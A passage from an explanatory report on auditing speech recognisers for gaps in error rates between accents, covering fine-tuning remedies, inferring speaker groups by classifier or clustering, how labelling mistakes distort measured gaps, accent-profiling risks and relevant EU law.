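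All these figures come from the team that built the adapter. An auditor who wants to use ORCA should repeat the comparison with the full recogniser, on speakers who were not in the adapter's training data.

### Training on accented speech

The more conventional remedy is to train the recogniser on transcribed speech from speakers it recognises poorly. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* does this with Whisper and 26 accents from the Edinburgh corpus. Plain fine-tuning cut Whisper large's average error rate from 58.3% to 26.7%, and the gap between the best and worst accents from 114.0 to 30.1 points.

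The starting point was unusually bad. A gap of 114 points means that at least one group's error rate was above 100%, which requires a lot of inserted words. Whisper did far better when Sanabria and colleagues tested it on the same corpus. The fine-tuning therefore probably repaired repetition loops or similar failures as well as helping with accents, so a gap is unlikely to shrink this much on a recogniser that already works properly.

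The team also tried training objectives designed for fairness, such as minimising the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. Combining several of these with ordinary training gave a lower average error rate than plain fine-tuning for all five sizes of Whisper, but a larger gap for four of them. For Whisper large, the combined objectives brought the average down to 24.1%, with a gap of 30.8 points. Most of the benefit came from training on accented speech rather than from the fairness objectives.

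Another approach gives the model separate components, called experts, for different kinds of speech. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, added five experts, one for each accent in the training data, at each of three points in a Conformer-type encoder. At first, training uses accent labels to send each recording mainly to the expert for its accent. Later it drops the labels and the model selects experts from the sound alone, so using the system doesn't require accent labels.

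The large version's error rate on nine accents absent from the fine-tuning data fell from 17.3% to 12.5%. The team built the system in stages. Adding experts without accent labels lowered the rate to 15.4%, adding the labels lowered it to 14.2%, and giving each expert its own transcription objective lowered it to 12.5%. Accent labels therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement. In the small version, average errors also fell, but the gap between the best- and worst-served accents stayed at about 23 points because the best-served accents improved as much as the worst-served.

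Experts can also specialise in sounds. *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* assigns one expert to vowels and five to types of consonant. The researchers reasoned that speakers with different first languages often change the same sounds. Each expert is a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a pair of small trainable grids of numbers added to the original model, whose own weights stay frozen. The researchers trained on speakers of five of the six first languages in L2-ARCTIC and tested on speakers of the sixth, repeating this for each language.

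Errors fell for all six languages. The Vietnamese error rate, the highest, fell from 29.2% to 18.1%. The lowest rate was 9.3% before adaptation (Hindi) and 5.2% after it (Korean), so the gap between the highest and lowest narrowed from 20.0 to 12.9 points. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed it to 14.6 points. It isn't clear that the specialisation by sound caused the improvement. The separate model that controlled when each expert was active identified the right type of sound only 36% of the time on this speech, and the study did not compare the results with those from random assignments.

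Telling the system the speaker's accent may help further. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) uses a separate LoRA for each accent and reports better results when the accent is known during transcription. The user must then state their accent, or the software must predict it.

Fine-tuning has also narrowed smaller gaps. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, it cut the gap between the best and worst of four accent groups from 2.3 to 1.5 points for NVIDIA's Nemotron and from 2.7 to 1.7 points for Parakeet. The table compares these results, where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

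| What changed | Accents tested | Average error rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, Whisper large | 26, Edinburgh corpus | 58.3% → 26.7% | 114.0 → 30.1 |
| Accent experts, large Conformer | 14, Common Voice | 13.6% → 10.0% | 20.3 → 14.7 |
| Accent experts, small Conformer | 14, Common Voice | 20.9% → 16.7% | 22.7 → 23.0 |
| Experts for types of sound | 6 first languages, L2-ARCTIC | 17.9% → 10.0% | 20.0 → 12.9 |
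| Fine-tuning, Nemotron | 4 broad groups, voice assistant | 18.2% → 16.1% | 2.3 → 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning, Parakeet | 4 broad groups, voice assistant | 16.6% → 16.5% | 2.7 → 1.7 |

Parakeet's gap shrank by a full point while its average error rate barely changed. Either the worst-served group was a small part of the test data, or transcripts got worse for some of the better-served speakers. An auditor can find out by comparing each group's error rate before and after the change, and so avoid counting it as an improvement if the gap closed only because other groups' transcripts got worse.

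The gains may also depend on the collection used for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on L2-ARCTIC learns the collection's microphones, room and style of sentence along with its accents, and all of these help it when it is tested on other speakers from the same collection. On recordings from other sources, the recogniser could lose much of its improvement, as He and Beigi's accent classifiers did. Testing the fine-tuned system on a second collection with the same accents, ideally one of conversation, would show how much of the narrowing carries over to the people who will use it.

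## Auditing when speakers' backgrounds are not recorded

Companies that run voice assistants and dictation services usually have many recordings but no information about the speakers' accents or first languages. Privacy rules may also stop their engineers from inferring them. Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, say that their team at Meta was not allowed to use ZIP codes or analyse the voices in voice-assistant recordings, and did not know which groups were in its training data.

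An auditor who can analyse the voices can infer speaker groups either by using a classifier to predict each speaker's accent or by clustering similar voices without labelling the clusters.

### Labelling voices with an accent classifier

To build the accent classifier in *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined 11 collections of English speech and converted their accent labels into a single list of 16 accents, including Scottish, South Asian and Slavic. They ran the recordings through a speech model such as Whisper large, took a weighted average of its layers' outputs, and trained a small network to predict the accent from that average. An auditor can run the classifier on unlabelled recordings, discard low-confidence predictions, and calculate a word error rate for each predicted accent.

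With Whisper large, the classifier was right 92.8% of the time when choosing among three broad groups (North America, the British Isles and everywhere else) and 75.8% of the time among the 16 accents. The team then checked whether predicted labels lead to the same conclusions as real ones. They transcribed VCTK, a collection of read English, with a version of wav2vec 2.0 so that the recogniser and the classifier would have different designs. North American speakers had the lowest error rate under both sets of labels.

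*Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check for German and Mandarin, keeping only guesses with a probability above 0.7. Speakers of standard Mandarin had the fewest errors and speakers of Southwestern Mandarin the most, again under both sets of labels.

These checks show that a classifier can rank groups correctly, but an audit must also measure the gap between them. The Mandarin and German test recordings came from the same collections as the training data, whereas a company's recordings would not. The classifier also tends to confuse neighbouring dialects. The most common Mandarin mistake, at 21.3%, was between Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu. If a recogniser did badly on only one of them, mislabelled speakers would make it look better on that dialect and worse on the other.

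An accent classifier's accuracy can vary a lot between accents. Kim, Lu and colleagues at Google trained one on Common Voice in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024). One version averaged 72.4% across accents, but was right about 90% of the time for American and Indian speakers and less than half the time for Australian and English ones. Giving more weight in training to the worst-recognised accent raised the average only to 73.4%, but nearly halved the spread between accents.

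An accent classifier's mistakes can also depend on how somebody is speaking. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, one person dictated messages while deliberately moving between American, South Asian, British and Irish English. A classifier labelled 62% of the ordinary speech as American and 29% as South Asian, but it labelled 98% of the whispered speech as American. Zoom's recogniser had an error rate of 7.4% on messages read in a quiet room and 34.7% on whispered ones. An audit that combined ordinary and whispered speech and grouped it by the classifier's labels would therefore have assigned most of the whispering errors to the American group.

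Some traits are also hard to infer from a voice. Herron and colleagues could barely detect ethnicity with their probes and could not reliably detect socio-economic background. An audit based on inferred ethnicity could therefore easily miss speech recognizers' higher error rates for Black Americans.

### Grouping voices by similarity

Clustering doesn't require a list of accents. It usually starts with speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a model trained to tell people apart. Recordings of similar voices get similar numbers. The most common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each recording to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its recordings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

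In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) looked for badly served users of Amazon's voice assistant. They sorted voices into 50 clusters, ranked the clusters by how confident the recogniser was in its own transcripts, and treated the lowest 10% as the worst-served group. The relative gap in word error rate between the best- and worst-served groups was 65%, compared with 41.7% when they grouped users by ZIP code and census data. Grouping by ZIP code hides some of the difference because only 40% of the speech from the low-scoring areas sounded like the group those areas were supposed to represent.

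The larger gap doesn't show that clustering is better at finding disadvantaged people. Low confidence tends to accompany errors, so picking the clusters with the lowest confidence is close to picking the ones with the most errors. The speakers in those clusters might share an accent, but they might equally be children, people with colds or people in noisy kitchens. Dheram and colleagues didn't analyse who was in them. An auditor who copies the method should choose the clusters using half of the recordings and measure the gap on the other half, so that chance doesn't exaggerate it.

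Veliche and Fung cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces and computed an embedding of 192 numbers for each piece. They compressed these embeddings and sorted them into 50 clusters. To compare the clusters with real groups, they also plotted embeddings for test speakers who had stated their own backgrounds.

| Trait | Did similar speakers group together? |
|---|---|
| Gender | Yes, more clearly than for any other trait |
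| Non-native accents and native accents from outside the US | Yes, as two distinct groups |
| Regions of the United States | Not clearly |
| Age | Only loosely |
| Ethnicity | Not reliably; Hispanic speakers grouped with either white or Black speakers |

These judgements come from plots that each varied one trait and kept the others fixed. In a full collection, all traits vary at once, so differences in gender and individual voice may hide accents that look distinct in a plot.

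Veliche and Fung conclude that clusters are better than stated ethnicity or location for making a recogniser fairer, because those labels are poor guides to how people sound. That may be true for training, but an auditor who used clusters instead of ethnicity could miss a real gap between ethnic groups. Their recogniser had an error rate of 8.65% for Black speakers and 6.15% for white speakers, although ethnicity didn't produce clear clusters. When they retrained it with each recording's cluster number as an extra input, the rates fell to 8.31% and 5.79%, but the gap barely changed, from 2.50 points to 2.52.

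Later work has found more structure in the embeddings. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings*, Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) started with each recording as its own group and repeatedly merged the closest groups, producing a tree of clusters within clusters. The clusters corresponded well to speaker identity, gender and nationality, though nationality is only a rough guide to accent.

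Kim and colleagues obtained clusters that matched accents more closely by clustering the output of their accent classifier instead of speaker embeddings. They trained the classifier without Indian speakers, then sorted test recordings into six clusters, one of which matched the Indian speakers. Some recordings labelled American lay among the Indian ones. The team listened to a sample of these, and every one sounded closer to Indian English. Clustering can therefore help an auditor check accent labels as well as replace them.

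Inferred groups can also help narrow a gap. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a recogniser on YouTube speech and tested it on Indian speakers. Its error rate was 15.2% after training on randomly chosen speech, 14.4% on speech chosen by clustering, and 13.7% on speech chosen by a classifier that could recognise Indian accents. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, also found that a classifier worked better than clustering. Correcting for gender reduced a measure of the gap between men and women by 42% with true labels, 29% with a classifier's labels and 20% with voice clusters. The gender classifier was right 94.4% of the time, so even a few mistakes probably reduced the benefit.

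### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 10% for native speakers and 20% for non-native speakers. An auditor has recordings from 100 of each and a classifier that labels 80% of each group correctly, with random mistakes. The 100 people it labels native are 80 native speakers and 20 non-native ones, so their average error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12%. The 100 it labels non-native average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18%. The measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

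More generally, if the mistakes are random within each group:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "native" labels that are right + share of "non-native" labels that are right − 1)

The measured gap here is 10 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 6. An auditor who knew both shares could divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 10.

The loss is greater when one group is small. If 10% of users are non-native and a classifier is right 80% of the time for each group, only 31% of the speakers it labels non-native actually are, and the measured gap shrinks to 2.8 points.

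A classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because a strong accent is easier for it to detect and often harder for a recogniser to transcribe. Suppose half of the non-native speakers have strong accents and an error rate of 28%, while the rest have mild accents and a rate of 12%, so their average is still 20%. Suppose also that 20 of the native speakers have regional accents and an error rate of 18%, while the other 80 have a rate of 8%, which keeps their average at 10%. The table shows what an auditor would measure with different kinds of classifier mistakes.

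| Labels | Labelled native | Labelled non-native | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 80% right, random mistakes | 12.0% | 18.0% | 6.0 points |
| 80% right, but every non-native mistake is a mild accent | 10.4% | 19.6% | 9.2 points |
| The same, and every native mistake is a regional accent | 8.8% | 21.2% | 12.4 points |
| As above, with mild and regional accents discarded as uncertain | 8.0% | 28.0% | 20.0 points |

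The three rows with 80% accuracy have gaps of 6, 9.2 and 12.4 points, so knowing a classifier's accuracy isn't enough to correct the result. Dividing 12.4 by 0.6 would give 20.7 points, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected 12.4.

In the last row, every remaining label is correct, but the gap is twice its real size because only the extremes are left. Discarding uncertain guesses is standard practice, and both *Vox-Profile* and *Voxlect* did it in their checks. An auditor who does this should report the gap at several confidence cut-offs. If the gap keeps growing as the cut-off rises, the audit is probably selecting strong accents.

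Lenders have the same problem with race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US credit card and car loan companies have to show they don't discriminate but mostly can't ask applicants their race. Regulators have inferred race from surnames and addresses, and this method supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Researchers later found that the method tends to exaggerate racial gaps.

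In one of the paper's examples, everyone in a rich neighbourhood gets a loan and nobody in a poor one does. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true difference in approval rates is 40 points. Software that assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood would report a difference of 100 points. Its mistakes are correlated with loan approval, because the people it mislabels as advantaged are exactly the disadvantaged people who got loans.

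Chen and colleagues suggest using the probabilities instead of forcing a choice. Someone with an 80% chance of being non-native counts as 0.8 of a person in the non-native average and 0.2 in the native one. This keeps everyone in the audit, but it has its own bias:

error in a group's average = −(average covariance, among people with the same score, between belonging to the group and the outcome) / (group's share of all people)

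In the example with random mistakes, suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 80% to every label it chooses. The weighted averages are then 13.2% for native speakers and 16.8% for non-native speakers, a gap of 3.6 points, which is even smaller than with forced labels. The weighted method gives the true gap only if people with the same score have the same error rate regardless of group. This could be roughly true for an audio classifier if its score measured accent strength and the accent caused the errors.

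*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that the data generally can't determine a gap between inferred groups without strong assumptions. Suppose the auditor in the example knows that the two labelled groups have error rates of 12% and 18% and that 80% of the labels in each are right, but knows nothing about who the mislabelled people are. The true error rate for non-native speakers could then be anywhere from 30 points higher to 30 points lower than the rate for native speakers. The extremes are implausible because they require a recogniser to make no errors at all for one group, but the estimate of about 10 points depends on assuming that the labelling mistakes are random.

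An auditor can test that assumption by running both the classifier and the recogniser on speech from a small sample of people who have stated their backgrounds. If the recogniser's error rate is about the same for non-native speakers the classifier mislabelled as for those it labelled correctly, and likewise for native speakers, the simple correction is reasonable. The sample has to resemble the recordings in the main audit, because a classifier tested on clear reading could make different mistakes on whispers or phone calls.

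An auditor also has to decide whether to measure gaps between first languages or between accents. If a classifier groups someone who grew up speaking Hindi but sounds American with American speakers, that is a mistake if the label means first language, but not if it means accent. To find ways of speaking that a recogniser handles badly, grouping people by how they sound may be more useful than asking where they come from. The report should then describe the result as a gap between voices that the classifier separates, not between people of different origins.

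### Profiling people by accent

Software that sorts recordings by accent for an audit can also sort callers, job applicants or migrants. Even low accuracy is enough for useful profiling, and the people affected may never know that anyone has analysed their voices.

Asylum cases are the best-known example. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect-recognition software since 2017 to help check where applicants without identity papers come from. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates how likely the speech is to belong to each of several dialects. Caseworkers can consider the result alongside other evidence.

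Even a fairly accurate system would wrongly flag many people's stated origins as false. Suppose that 1,000 applicants say they are Syrian, 900 of them are telling the truth, and the system is right 80% of the time. It would flag 180 truthful applicants and 80 untruthful ones, so 69% of those flagged would be telling the truth.

Even a correct dialect label may not show which country a speaker comes from, because dialects cross borders. *Voxlect* sorts Arabic into five groups, and its best classifier was right 94.2% of the time. But one group, Levantine, includes the speech of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan, so labelling every Levantine speaker correctly still wouldn't distinguish Syrians from Lebanese people.

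*Vox-Profile* warns against using its classifiers to profile individuals or decide who is eligible for something. The licence for most of its models forbids using them to "detect or infer any legally protected class or aspect of any person". Since the models predict sex, age and accent, it is hard to see how even a well-meant audit could use all of them without risking a breach of the licence.

Both classifiers' documentation also lists Fair-Speech as a source of accent training data, although Veliche and colleagues describe a ban on predicting its speakers' labels. The teams may have had permission, but an auditor should check the terms of both a classifier and its training data.

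Clustering speakers is less intrusive than labelling their accents, but it isn't anonymous. Speaker embeddings come from a model built to recognise individuals, so a company that stores them holds something like a voiceprint for each user. Veliche and Fung limited this risk by giving the recogniser only cluster numbers during training and the same "unknown" number for every recording when the system was in use.

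### EU rules on inferring and using these traits

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions that include explicit consent and, under certain conditions, scientific research. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 even if they reveal a sensitive trait only by inference. First language isn't on the list of protected traits, but a label such as "Tamil accent" may well reveal ethnic origin, though "non-native" reveals much less. A company that infers accents from its users' recordings should therefore assume that Article 9 may apply.

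The AI Act also regulates software that sorts people by biometric data, which can include the voice. Article 5 bans systems that do this to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Ethnic origin, nationality and language aren't on that list, so the ban doesn't clearly cover an accent classifier, though it could if somebody used the accent to infer race.

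The same article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. An auditor who labels stored recordings to compare error rates has a good argument that this exemption applies, if the company obtained the recordings lawfully. The exemption is hard to claim for labelling individual callers to decide how to treat them.

Systems outside the ban may still count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists software that infers sensitive or protected traits from biometric data and software that helps authorities examine asylum applications. The Act's duties for these systems, such as risk management and human oversight, do not yet apply.

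As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the Act also makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

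An ordinary voice assistant usually isn't high-risk, so the 2024 wording gave its maker no such permission. An amendment took effect in July 2026. The European Commission's proposal for it would have extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, and loosened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Before relying on the permission, an auditor should check the amended Act for who can use it and which test applies. The permission covers only the use of sensitive data, so inferred labels may still be inaccurate.

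### Asking people instead

The simplest approach is to invite users to share some recordings and answer a few questions about their background. Their consent solves much of the legal problem, and their answers avoid the classifier's mistakes. If a service has a million users and one in 200 agrees, the company has 5,000 labelled speakers, nearly five times as many as the Sonos collection. The recordings also come from real use of the product.

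*Lahjoita puhetta* (2022), which describes the speech that volunteers gave to Finland's donation campaign, compares error rates by dialect, age, gender, topic and device. The ten-hour test set was too small to divide this way, so the team also ran a recogniser on the rest of the transcribed speech. Groups with more training speech generally had fewer errors. Smartphone recordings had a lower error rate than computer recordings, so the details that volunteers give about their equipment can help an auditor separate the effect of a device from that of a dialect.

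Volunteers aren't typical users, however. Like any audit of a company's own users, this one would miss people who have given up on the recogniser. People who worry about how a company or government might use information about their origin are also likely to decline the invitation.

Paid panels let the auditor decide who takes part. Meta and Sonos both used them to record their collections of voice commands. An auditor can recruit 150 people from each group, balance the groups by age and gender, and ask for consent to every planned use. Recruiting is expensive, and paid participants who know they are being recorded may speak more carefully than people do in everyday use. A panel is still the best choice for testing for a gap of a given size between known groups, especially when one of the groups is rare among the company's users.

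Outsiders can audit a product without the company's help and have no reason to hide embarrassing results. In a small test in Washington State, Scott and colleagues found average error rates of 23% for Chicanx speakers and 21% for speakers from the Yakama Nation, compared with 15% for white speakers. Apple's and Google's recognisers had error rates ten percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, while IBM's error rate was 21% for both groups. With so few speakers, these differences between companies could be due to chance, but an auditor could repeat the test with more people for little more than the cost of recruiting them.

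Synthetic voices make outside audits even cheaper, because the auditor assigns the accent and no speaker has to disclose their background. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* used them to test closed commercial systems. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the team shuffled the group labels among voices, keeping each voice's recordings together. But its quality control may have hidden part of the problem. The team transcribed every synthetic recording and regenerated the 3.1% whose transcripts differed from the script by more than 5%, which would tend to replace the pronunciations that are hardest for recognisers with easier ones.

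Outside auditors can't measure how a product performs on its actual users, and the company can change the product soon after the test. The company has its users' recordings but no record of their backgrounds. The two could make up for each other's limits if the auditor recruited a panel of speakers with known backgrounds and the company ran their recordings through the same software its customers use. The company would also have to let the auditor publish the error rate for each group.
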